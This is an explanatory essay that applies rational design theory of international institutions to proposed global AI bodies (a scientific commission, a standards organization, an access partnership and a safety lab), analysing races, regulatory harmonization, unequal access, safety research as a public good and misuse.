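# Which cooperation problems would the proposed international AI institutions solve?

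## What are the four proposed institutions, and what is a cooperation problem?

Four designs recur in proposals for international artificial intelligence (AI) institutions: a commission of scientists that reports on risks and benefits, an organization that sets safety standards and may check whether states meet them, a partnership that gives its members access to advanced systems, and a shared laboratory for safety research. States would work together through these institutions, often alongside companies and researchers. All four are based on the assumption that states would do better acting together than alone. If so, something must already be preventing them from acting together, and a new institution is useful to the extent that it removes that obstacle.

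### The debate of 2023

Calls for a world body on AI became common in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became widely used. In April, Marcus and Reuel argued for one in *The Economist*, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to oversee systems far more capable than people. This body would inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. In June, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured such an agency. Global News reported that he added that only member states could create it.

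Other writers preferred other models, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so much of the debate was about analogies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) started instead from the benefits and risks to be managed. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and by "advanced AI" they meant systems that are both highly capable and general purpose. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for Google DeepMind's readers, Ho (2023) granted that analogies are a useful start but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. On this view, it is better to ask first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions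 that management requires, and only then which organizations could perform them.

### Eight functions and four objectives

Ho and colleagues list eight functions. Four concern science and technology: conducting or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and distributing access to it, including the training and infrastructure people need to use it. The other four concern rules. An international body could set safety norms and standards, help countries put them into practice, monitor compliance through audits, certificates or licences, and control inputs, meaning the models, data and computing power that go into dangerous systems.

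These functions serve four objectives. The first is to spread beneficial technology to societies that lack the money, infrastructure or training to use advanced AI. The second is to harmonize regulation, which would remove the friction caused by differing national rules, since developers may refuse to export to countries whose rules are unsuitable. The third is to ensure safe development and use, which needs international action because accidents and misuse cross borders, so one state's regulation may fail to protect even its own territory. The fourth is to manage geopolitical risk factors that arise from competition between states, since a government that expects large strategic gains from AI may be unwilling to regulate it adequately.

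The table links functions to objectives and institutions. Ho and colleagues answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a function would serve an objective.

| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonizing regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | Joint safety research project |
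| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Scientific commission |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Benefit-sharing collaborative |
| Distribute and enable access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Benefit-sharing collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Standards and monitoring organization |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Standards and monitoring organization |
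| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Standards and monitoring organization |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Standards and monitoring organization |

Every function gets at least a "maybe" for safe development. In the geopolitical risk column, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a "yes", while building consensus, doing safety research, setting standards and helping to apply them get a "no". By the paper's assessment, then, neither the scientific commission nor the joint safety research project would directly address rivalry between states, which Ho and colleagues expect to weaken regulation.

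The two functions with a firm "yes", monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, are also the least settled part of the plan. Ho and colleagues say that the standards and monitoring organization would "possibly" monitor compliance. The table also assigns this organization control of inputs, but their list of its tasks does not include it. Their only existing example of input control is the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Some states impose these controls on another, so they provide little evidence about whether rivals would accept a common control.

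Safety research has no firm "yes" in any column. The "maybe" for safe development depends on whether an international effort would speed up safety research or spread its results more widely, a question Ho and colleagues left open in 2023. All these entries are judgements based on a few pages of argument, but they are a useful record of what a well-informed group of designers expected each body to achieve.

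### What each institution would do

The scientific commission, which Ho and colleagues call the Commission on Frontier AI, would convene experts to assess the evidence and report where they agree. Its subjects might include AI's uses in development, the effect of regulation on innovation, and capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses. It would be modeled on the IPCC, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, and the Montreal Protocol panel that assesses the ozone layer. Experts would dominate the working groups, and the main decision-making bodies would draw members from all regions. The commission could inform policy without prescribing it, as the IPCC tries to do.

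The standards and monitoring organization (the Advanced AI Governance Organization in the 2023 proposal) would write safety standards for the most capable systems and help national regulators apply them. It might also check compliance. The least intrusive way is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. A stricter way is to review whether countries have adopted good regulations, as ICAO does for aviation and the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The most intrusive way is for inspectors to look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites.

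A benefit-sharing collaborative would obtain or build advanced AI and give its members access. Ho and colleagues call it the Frontier AI Collaborative and envision a partnership of governments and companies like Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. It could buy access from leading developers, or pay them to make systems that work in neglected languages and places. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that access could reward states for accepting safety rules, and that a technologically strong neutral coalition could make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in a race.

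The AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory for safety research, on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that own them. Its researchers would study how to test systems for dangerous capabilities, train them to behave reliably and deploy them securely. Ho and colleagues expect that the United States, Britain, leading AI companies and civil society groups would start it, and that membership would widen later.

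### What a cooperation problem is

Explaining why these bodies do not already exist requires the idea of a cooperation problem, a situation in which states could all gain from acting together, but their separate incentives or lack of information make this difficult.

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's self-interested policies happen to help the others reach their goals, so no government has to adjust and there is no need for an institution. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might conflict, and they change them to suit one another. Keohane's example is trade among friendly countries. All of them may gain from open markets overall, but each government is under pressure to protect the industries that lose, and the usual first result is conflict. A shared gain therefore does not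 guarantee cooperation, though it is necessary. If one side prefers no agreement to mutual restraint, the situation is a deadlock, and better institutional design will not help.

Three kinds of cooperation problem are basic, and all of them turn up in ordinary life.

**Temptation to cheat.** Two shopkeepers on the same street both want Sundays off, so they agree to close. Each would do even better by opening while the other stays shut, and both know this. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, call this an enforcement problem, in which an arrangement makes everyone better off but some parties still gain by breaking it. The severity of the problem varies widely. It is extreme in arms control when a surprise first strike could paralyse the victim, because a single breach may then be decisive.

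**Disagreement over which rule to adopt.** Two offices merge and need one calendar program. Either program would work, and both offices would rather share the other's program than keep two, but each prefers its own because the other office would then have to retrain. This is a distribution problem, since the possible agreements divide the benefits and burdens differently. Once the choice is made, there is little reason to cheat, because an office that went back to its old program would only cut itself off. Koremenos and colleagues give technical standards as a case with no enforcement problem at all. The danger is that the parties never agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds the same structure in Thomas Hobbes's theory of the state, where everyone is safer under some ruler, but different rulers favour different people, and a war over the choice can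 leave them with none.

**Free riding on a public good.** A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, so people may free ride by leaving the work to others. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the work will stop if he drops out. A thousand owners will struggle to agree, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The meadow may then stay wet, or a few owners may drain it for everyone.

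Koremenos and colleagues group free riding with cheating because in both the individual's incentive runs against the group's. The difference still matters in practice, because a free rider may never have made a promise to break and is harder to punish. The honest shopkeeper can punish a cheat by opening the next Sunday and taking back his customers, but an owner who stops digging in protest makes the meadow wetter for everyone, including himself.

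Joint action can fail even when nobody's interests conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals. They would have met if they had known which cathedral was meant. The shopkeepers don't lack this kind of information, so a report on the value of Sunday rest would not reduce their temptation to open.

### From functions to problems

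An institution's function is what it does, and a cooperation problem is the reason states do not already do it themselves. The same function can address quite different problems, and what it achieves depends on the problem.

Safety standards show the difference. Suppose every government wants a common test for dangerous capabilities, but each wants it modelled on its own law. They need somewhere to bargain, but the standard they choose should need little enforcement. Suppose instead that each government would gain by letting its own companies skip the test while foreign rivals take it. The same standard would then achieve little unless someone could detect and penalize skipping.

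Ho and colleagues are aware of this. They reserve monitoring for cases in which states have reason to undercut each other's regulation, and they say in a footnote that AI safety is a public good and may therefore lack funds. But they assemble the institutions by grouping functions that support one another and that some existing organization already combines, rather than by using these diagnoses. These are sensible grounds for a first sketch, but they don't establish that the functions in a group address the same obstacle, or that a precedent will work outside its original setting. ICAO's standards, for instance, have force partly because states close their airspace to flights from countries without its certification. An AI body could copy ICAO's committees and still lack a comparable way to enforce its standards.

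The grouping is also one of several, and Ho and colleagues say explicitly that they are not arguing it is the most promising. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models. One of these, stabilization and emergency response, has no counterpart among the eight functions. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) again lists four functions, but one is collective security, and it predicts that a loose collection of overlapping institutions will share the work.

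Matching institutions to problems is therefore a further step. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, which Duncan Snidal of Nuffield College, Oxford, co-wrote two decades before the 2023 paper he also co-wrote, helps with that step. It assumes that states deliberately design institutions to solve particular problems, and it links features of the problem to features of the institution. In the article, Koremenos and colleagues say governments should first ask whether they need an international institution at all, since their national capacities may be enough or they may already be converging on a tacit arrangement.

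## How does rational design theory connect a problem to the form of an institution?

Governments that want a new institution have to settle who may join it, what it covers and how it makes decisions. Koremenos and colleagues assume that governments fit these choices to the problem, so different problems should lead to different forms. Their theory describes a problem by four features and an institution by five, and links the two lists with 16 conjectures. It covers only explicit arrangements that the parties have negotiated, not tacit understandings. These arrangements include the World Health Organization and also diplomatic immunity, which has rules but no headquarters.

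### Describing the problem

Koremenos and colleagues illustrate a distribution problem with Canada and the United States, which both fish for salmon off the west coast. In their example, the two governments know how many fish their fleets will catch in total and disagree only about each country's share. The severity of the problem depends on how strongly each side prefers its own favourite agreement to the other's. There is no problem if both have the same favourite, and it is worst when every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

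The severity of an enforcement problem depends on the temptation to cheat. One measure of it is the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can last. A discount factor is the value someone puts today on a gain that arrives one period later, as a fraction of the same gain now. Suppose a Sunday is worth 3 to each of the two shopkeepers if both close, 1 if both open, and 5 to a shopkeeper who opens alone, and that after one breach both open every Sunday. A cheat gains 2 once and loses 2 on every later Sunday. With a discount factor of *d*, those later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, so cheating brings no net gain if *d* is at least one half. If opening alone were worth 9, the cheat would gain 6, and *d* would have to be at least three quarters. The general formula for the threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the reward for cheating alone, *R* the reward when both cooperate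 and *P* the reward when neither does. The threshold depends on these rewards, not on how patient the shopkeepers actually are.

Number means how many actors matter to a problem and how unequal they are. Sulphur from factories in the American Midwest causes acid rain in Canada and New England, so that problem involves two countries. Greenhouse gases from the same factories involve every country. Inequality matters because a few states may dominate the market for a good such as copper, even if many produce it. Number is a feature of the problem, unlike membership, which the institution's designers choose.

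States can be uncertain about each other's behaviour, the state of the world, or each other's preferences. States that give up technologies for chemical weapons may have no way of knowing whether others have done the same. Several states claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea without knowing how much oil lies there. When India tested nuclear weapons, other governments could not tell whether it wanted to dominate Pakistan or to defend itself against China. Such uncertainty about preferences is hard to remove because states often have reasons to misrepresent what they want.

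One dispute can involve all three kinds of uncertainty. When European governments restricted American beef from cattle treated with hormones, it was unclear whether they wanted to protect consumers' health or farmers' profits. It was also unclear whether the hormones were dangerous. Labels would have let shoppers decide, but people doubted that anyone could check the labels. A panel appointed by the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the hormones were not dangerous, which removed only the scientific uncertainty.

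### Describing the institution

Membership can be narrow, as in the G-7 group of rich countries, or nearly universal, as in the UN. Scope is the range of issues an institution covers. A 1965 agreement between the United States and Canada dealt only with trade in cars, while the WTO covers most trade. Designers can also widen scope to win agreement, which is called issue linkage. For example, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

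Centralization is the extent to which a single body performs important tasks. These tasks may be modest, such as the International Monetary Fund's collection of statistics on its members' balance of payments. An institution can be centralized in one task and decentralized in another. For example, the WTO's panels judge trade disputes, but the injured country has to retaliate itself.

Control concerns how members make decisions, and Koremenos and colleagues concentrate on voting. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, while five states can veto resolutions in the Security Council. Flexibility is how an institution accommodates new circumstances. An escape clause lets a government suspend an obligation during, for example, a sudden surge of steel imports, without changing the rest of the agreement. Commodity agreements allow deeper change because they usually expire after five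 to seven years, when members must renegotiate them.

### The assumptions and the conjectures

The theory assumes that states and other actors design institutions on purpose to advance their joint interests, and that future gains are valuable enough to support cooperation. It also assumes that setting up and running an institution takes resources, and that states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result.

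The assumption about future gains matters most. In the shopkeepers' case, it means both are patient enough to pass the threshold. Koremenos and colleagues think the assumption generally holds among modern states, which deal with one another constantly, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else. The assumption could fail for AI if a government expected a short race to produce a lasting advantage. The threat of losing future cooperation would then deter nobody, and the conjectures would help little in choosing a form.

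Each conjecture describes how one design feature changes when one feature of the problem changes and all else stays the same. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change, such as more centralization, but not an absolute level. Eight case studies accompanied the theory, on subjects including NATO's enlargement, river pollution and the treatment of prisoners of war. The closing article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), tallies the results. The counts below include results it marks as weak or qualified.

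| Conjecture | Statement | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem grows | 0 | 3 |
| M2 | Membership becomes more restrictive as uncertainty about preferences grows | 2 | 0 |
| M3 | Membership becomes more inclusive as the distribution problem grows | 3 | 0 |
| S1 | Scope widens as number grows | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | Scope widens as the distribution problem grows | 1 | 1 |
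| S3 | Scope widens as the enforcement problem grows | 1 | 0 |
| C1 | Centralization increases with uncertainty about behaviour | 2 | 1 |
| C2 | Centralization increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 2 | 1 |
| C3 | Centralization increases with number | 2 | 0 |
| C4 | Centralization increases as the enforcement problem grows | 3 | 1 |
| V1 | Each member's control decreases as number grows | 0 | 1 |
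| V2 | Control becomes more unequal as contributions become more unequal | 1 | 0 |
| V3 | Each member's control increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 2 | 0 |
| F1 | Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 5 | 0 |
| F2 | Flexibility increases as the distribution problem grows | 3 | 1 |
| F3 | Flexibility decreases as number grows | 1 | 0 |

### Who should be a member?

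M1 comes from the study of collective action. Free riding is easier in larger groups, and a single unreliable member can disrupt cooperation among the others, who may have to suspend it to punish that member. A small group avoids much of this. If it also keeps the benefits for its members, outsiders have a reason to meet the conditions for joining. A military alliance can do this by declining to defend non-members, but no country can be excluded from the benefits of protecting the ozone layer.

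All three case studies that tested M1 contradicted it. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of German factories that dump chemicals into a river, harming the Dutch downstream. An agreement without Germany would be pointless, since Germany is the state whose behaviour has to change. They also observe that institutions rarely expel members, so exclusion is seldom a real punishment. M1 is therefore a poor guide when the state most tempted to cheat is also the one whose restraint matters most.

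Under M2, strict entry requirements reveal what a state wants. Countries that apply to join the WTO must first change important domestic laws, and a government that intends to keep the rules is more willing to do this than one that plans to break them. If joining required nothing, membership would reveal nothing about a state's intentions. Refusing to join can also reveal them, as when a state stays outside the Nonproliferation Treaty.

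Large groups have two advantages under M3. When only two states bargain, each may worry that the other will gain more, but this worry fades as more states take part. A larger group also allows more trades, so a state that does badly with one partner may do well with another.

The conjectures conflict when a problem involves both distribution and enforcement, as many real problems do, because enforcement calls for few members and distribution calls for many. Koremenos and colleagues admit that membership rules cannot solve both problems. They suggest a separate remedy for each, for example limiting membership to discourage cheating and widening the institution's scope so that members who lose on one issue can gain on another.

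### Linking issues

Widening an institution's scope helps with distribution because the winners on one issue can then compensate the losers (S2). For example, rich countries that care about the environment often offer development aid or technology to poorer countries whose participation they need. This exchange is more useful when each side cares more about its own issue.

Linkage can also discourage cheating (S3). The American government might give in to domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. The retaliation would be in a different market, but the threat of it deters cheating in the same way as the shopkeeper's threat to open next Sunday.

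States limit how many issues they link because each added issue takes time to negotiate and gives some government another chance to hold up the agreement until it gets better terms. A breakdown on one issue may also spread to the rest.

### What a central body can do

When states cannot observe one another's behaviour, a central body can collect and share the information (C1). Koremenos and colleagues compare it to the law merchant, a system in which a central figure kept records of traders' past behaviour and shared them with possible partners. Such a body can also explain what the information means. Because the WTO must authorize retaliation, other members can tell a punitive tariff from a new violation.

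C2 concerns uncertainty about the world itself. States can share the cost of research, as they do in Antarctica, and avoid duplicating work. A central body may also help when every state would benefit from shared knowledge but each has reasons to withhold or distort what it knows.

When an enforcement problem is severe, states may let a third party judge violations and impose penalties (C4). They are reluctant to do so, but weaker arrangements can still help. For example, under the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, national courts punish companies that pay bribes, and a central inspection system checks that governments are policing their own firms.

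The evidence for C4 is less encouraging for international bodies than it looks in the table. As Koremenos and colleagues point out, states did not delegate power to an international organization in either of the two cases that clearly support C4. One case concerned private companies that used arbitration, and in the other the United States played the central role. These cases support central enforcement in general but do not show that governments will entrust it to an international agency.

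### Votes and room for change

States that pay more, or whose cooperation is indispensable, demand more control (V2). Other states grant it to keep them in the institution. The UN's founders, for example, gave vetoes to the powers whose money and armed forces they needed. Governments are also risk-averse, so one that can't foresee where an institution will lead wants to be able to block decisions that would harm it (V3).

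Uncertainty about the state of the world gives states a reason to pool their knowledge and a reason to keep their vetoes, though they might do only one of these. In the case study of international aviation, governments faced an uncertain market and relied on strong individual control instead of a central organization.

The same uncertainty also favours flexibility (F1), because flexible terms let states gain from an agreement without being trapped if conditions change. For its first thirty years, the Antarctic Treaty could be changed only by unanimous consent, and its members met regularly to learn how it was working. After that, any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. All five case studies that examined F1 supported it, the best record of any conjecture. But governments may use an escape clause in situations it was not meant to cover, and Koremenos and colleagues accept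 that states will prefer rigid terms when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised.

### A procedure for judging a proposal

Koremenos and colleagues wrote mainly to explain existing institutions and gave no checklist for proposed ones. A procedure nevertheless follows from their conjectures:

1. Name the actors whose behaviour matters, what they want and how unequal they are.
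2. Find what prevents them from acting together. Check that they would all gain from agreement, and ask whether an existing institution could do the job.
3. Rank the features of the problem by severity before looking at the proposed institution.
4. Read off the form that the conjectures predict for the most severe features. If two conjectures conflict, ask which mechanism could really operate in this case.
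5. Compare that form with the proposal. Look for features that are missing, and for features that address no serious problem.

The cooperation problems have to be ranked before an institution is chosen, because rational design theory's sixteen conjectures support different designs and can justify almost any institution after the fact.

### Ozone as a worked example

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the mid-1980s a few industrial countries made most CFCs, but large developing countries could have expanded their own production.

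All countries would gain from a healthy ozone layer, whether or not they helped to protect it, so they had a strong incentive to free ride. The distribution problem was also severe. As Koremenos and colleagues note, different rules for cutting CFCs would impose very different costs on different states, and poorer countries did not want to give up cheap refrigeration. Uncertainty about the state of the world was high, since nobody knew how fast the damage would proceed or what substitutes would cost. Uncertainty about behaviour was moderate, because the chemicals came from a limited number of factories. Uncertainty about preferences was low, as it often is on environmental issues.

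M1 and M3 conflict in the case of the ozone layer. M1's remedy is to restrict the benefits to members, which is impossible when the benefit is an intact ozone layer, so the prediction should follow M3 and favour wide membership. The table compares the predicted form with the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 and later strengthened.

| Design feature | Predicted form | Montreal Protocol |
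|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all | Every UN member state has joined |
| Scope | Links to trade or money that reward joining and compensate losers | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, and since 1990 a fund has helped developing countries pay for the change |
| Centralization | Shared science and central reporting | Expert panels assess the evidence, and members report their production and trade every year |
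| Control | More influence for the largest users, and protection for each state against unwelcome decisions | At first, a vote to change the schedule of cuts needed two thirds of members, accounting for at least half of consumption, and bound the minority |
| Flexibility | Terms that can change as knowledge improves | Members can tighten the schedule without a new treaty, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply |

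The match is close on four features and mixed on control. The largest users had extra weight, as V2 predicts, but a state could be required to make deeper cuts even if it voted against them. V3 predicts the opposite, that scientific uncertainty would make governments insist on a veto. V1 fits better, because individual vetoes become impractical in a large group.

The trade restrictions also show why the mechanism behind a conjecture is more useful than its label. Governments couldn't exclude anyone from the ozone layer, but they could exclude non-members from trade in CFCs. This gave states a members-only benefit for joining, which is the idea behind M1, while membership stayed open to all. The example only illustrates the theory, since the treaty's success was well known long before anyone applied the theory to it in this way.

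### Power, ideas and existing institutions

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, objects that the theory takes enforcement and distribution problems as given. These problems result from what states want, how powerful they are, what they believe and which institutions they already have, but the framework includes none of these among its variables. He is most concerned about power, because six of the eight case studies involved distribution problems, and in such disputes a strong state can often bribe or pressure others into accepting its preferred terms.

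Koremenos and colleagues had already discussed power in their closing article, two years earlier, and saw no obstacle to adding it. Their example was the Rhine, where the Netherlands suffered from pollution that came from France, a stronger country, and had to pay for a reduction. A more powerful victim might have used threats instead. They also argued that leaving power out would distort the results only if it were correlated with the variables already included, and they saw no clear reason to expect that. Duffield replies that it is correlated, because power affects how much states worry about others' gains and how much being cheated harms them. He is right, because a breach that a strong state could easily absorb might ruin a weak one, so the same agreement can pose a mild enforcement problem for one party and a severe one for the other. Naming each actor's interests and capabilities at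 the start of the procedure meets part of the objection.

Existing institutions matter because using one may be easier than building another. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of patent rules. The World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the natural place for them, but the countries that produced most patents took the issue to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement.

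The role of ideas and norms is harder to settle. *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (Wendt 2001), published alongside the theory, suggested that on moral issues such as human rights, states may follow their sense of what is appropriate and prefer rigid rules. Koremenos and colleagues replied that, in a random sample of 149 agreements, 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of economic ones. This counts against the prediction of rigid rules, but it does not show that norms are unimportant.

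### Combinations and thin evidence

Each conjecture links one feature of a problem to one feature of an institution, but real problems combine several features. For example, a large group may cooperate without a central body if everyone can see what the others are doing, but even slight uncertainty about behaviour makes this much harder. Wider membership, broader scope and greater flexibility can all ease a distribution problem, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when states will choose one over another. Duffield argues that explaining such choices would have been the framework's greatest potential contribution.

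He also finds gaps in the conjectures, which by his count cover 16 of 35 possible links. For instance, none connects uncertainty about preferences to centralization. Koremenos and colleagues say in a footnote that such a link probably exists, because a state that accepts inspections by an organization like the IAEA reveals something about its goals before the inspectors find anything.

The closing article reported that nearly 70 percent of the case study findings strongly supported the conjectures. Duffield thinks this overstates the evidence. Nine of the 16 conjectures were tested in two case studies or fewer, and the case studies often recorded only whether a problem existed, not how severe it was. He also doubts some of the supporting results. One of the two for M2 came from a formal model of NATO that assumed different levels of uncertainty, and the other came from treaties on prisoners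 of war, which any state could join. M2 may still be correct, since its reasoning is clear, but the case studies do little to confirm it.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) describes a later project that addresses several of these weaknesses. The project uses a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers identifies the problems behind each agreement, and another answers more than 500 questions about its design, so that knowledge of the design does not influence the diagnosis. Koremenos also adds problems missing from the original list, including deadlock, and concedes that the 2001 conjectures did not consider how different problems might interact.

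### From explanation to advice

Wendt's central criticism is that a theory explaining why states chose certain institutions in the past may be a poor guide to choosing new ones. Design is concerned with the future and involves judgements about what is worth pursuing, so designers also need to know which institutions are effective and which values they should serve.

Koremenos and colleagues largely accept this. They set effectiveness aside to concentrate on design, but their theory assumes that states choose effective forms, and they see its ability to explain so many of states' choices as indirect support for that assumption. They agree that rational design can serve bad ends as well as good ones. They reject the charge of looking backwards, arguing that nobody can test a theory on choices states have not yet made, and that lessons from the past are useful if new problems resemble old ones.

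Wendt also objected that the theory treats uncertainty as a set of known possibilities with known odds. Koremenos and colleagues concede the point and say their theory would offer little to designers who knew nothing about the future, apart from ways to reduce their ignorance. They expect centralization, control and flexibility would still help in less extreme cases, but they did not derive any of their conjectures for those cases.

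Koremenos and colleagues mainly aim to explain institutions, but they also call their approach "an appropriate foundation for prescribing policy" and for evaluating existing institutions. Such advice could be useful because governments often do not know which design will solve their problem, and many attempts fail. However, its authority is limited because most of the evidence is about which designs states chose, and much less is about how well those designs worked. If a proposed institution differs from the predicted form, its designers should be able to explain why, but the difference alone does not prove that the proposal would fail.

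## Which cooperation problems does advanced AI create?

Governments compete to build the most capable AI systems and regulate them under incompatible rules. Some countries have far better access to the technology than others. Safety research gets less money than its benefits would justify, and people who want to misuse AI can work from whichever country supervises it least. These five problems involve different actors and incentives, so an institution that helps with one may not help with another.

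### The five issues

The competition over frontier capability is mainly between the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts Chinese AI investment at a projected $98 billion for 2025 and private American investment at $110 billion, and says the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. Each government may fear that restraint would let the other gain a lasting advantage, which makes the enforcement problem severe. A freeze at today's level would also create a distribution problem, because it would preserve the leader's advantage and the laggard would rather catch up first. Uncertainty makes both problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities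 are often wrong. The two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead and about whether each is keeping its promises.

Incompatible national rules are more like the case of the two merging offices that need one calendar program. The difficulty is choosing whose rule to adopt, and cheating is a minor concern. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare separate AI standards to two internets running in parallel, which would lose the savings from serving one large market. Cheating becomes a serious concern if governments weaken their rules to attract developers, because the dispute over rules is then part of the competition over capability.

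Unequal access is mostly a distribution problem rather than a free-riding problem, because a company can refuse a customer and a government can block chip exports. Countries without frontier developers want access on good terms. Countries with them want payment, influence, or assurance that buyers will not pass the technology to a rival. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many poorer countries put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own regulations. Unequal access is a cooperation problem only if the suppliers also gain from sharing, for instance through larger markets or wider acceptance of safety rules. Otherwise sharing is a form of aid, and the case for it rests on fairness.

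Safety research suffers from free riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that a company bears the costs of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. They add that safety and capability are entangled, because some safety measures advance capabilities and others need advanced capabilities to work. A government that shares its safety research may therefore strengthen a rival, and it may doubt the motives of a rival that asks for that research.

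Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate possible misuse with a small American drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power but running one takes far less, so misuse could start in many more countries than the few that build such models. Some governments need help because they lack the staff and equipment to supervise AI. Others may save money or attract business by not supervising it, and they will need a stronger reason to start.

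The table scores the five issues on the variables of rational design theory. The scores are judgements of severity based on these arguments.

| Issue | Distribution problem | Enforcement problem | Number | Uncertainty about behaviour | Uncertainty about the state of the world | Uncertainty about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition over frontier capability | High | High, unless it is a deadlock | Few, with two far ahead | High | High | High |
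| Incompatible national rules | High | Low | A few large markets and many followers | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Unequal access | High | Moderate | Many, very unequal | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Under-supplied safety research | Moderate | Moderate, mainly free riding | Few capable contributors | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Misuse through the least careful jurisdiction | Moderate | Moderate | Nearly every state | High | Moderate | Low |

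The number column counts states, although companies make many of the important decisions. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because companies are subject to national law and cannot break it as easily as states can break treaties. Even a country that is behind in technology can fine a multinational heavily. But they warn that the opportunity may not last, because governments that realize how far behind companies they are may try to catch up.

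### The best effort, the weakest effort and the total

Safety research and protection against misuse are both public goods, but they differ in which countries' efforts they depend on. The economist Scott Barrett explained the distinction in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some public goods depend on the single best effort. For example, one country that deflects an asteroid saves everyone. Others depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox remained a threat to every country until Somalia, the last place where it was spreading, stopped it in 1977. Still others, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depend on the sum of all efforts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

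Suppose three countries contribute 6, 3 and 1 units of effort. The world gets 6 units of a good that depends on the best effort, 1 unit if it depends on the weakest, and 10 if it depends on the sum. If the largest contributor adds one more unit, the best effort rises to 7 and the sum to 11, but the weakest effort is still 1. If the smallest contributor adds that unit instead, the weakest effort doubles to 2.

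Countries' incentives also depend on whether the best effort, the sum of efforts or the weakest effort decides the outcome. When the best effort decides it, a country with enough at stake may pay for everything itself. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for AI safety, using the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Free riding is most damaging when the sum matters, because each contribution is a small part of the total and most of its benefit goes to others. When the weakest effort matters, no country gains by doing more than the least careful one, but all may be willing to match a higher level if they expect the rest to reach it. Strong countries then have a selfish reason to pay for controls in weak ones, as rich countries helped pay to eradicate smallpox.

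A breakthrough in safety research is a best-effort good, provided its discoverers publish it. When research advances through many small results, progress is closer to the sum of everyone's efforts. But a safety method protects people only where developers apply it, and if one uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. A joint laboratory could therefore succeed in its research and still leave the world exposed to harm from developers who don't apply it. Preventing misuse through lax jurisdictions also depends on the weakest effort.

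Barrett treated mutual restraint, such as limits on nuclear weapons, as a separate case. The competition over frontier capability is a problem of mutual restraint, since each state wants the other to hold back.

### Restrain or race

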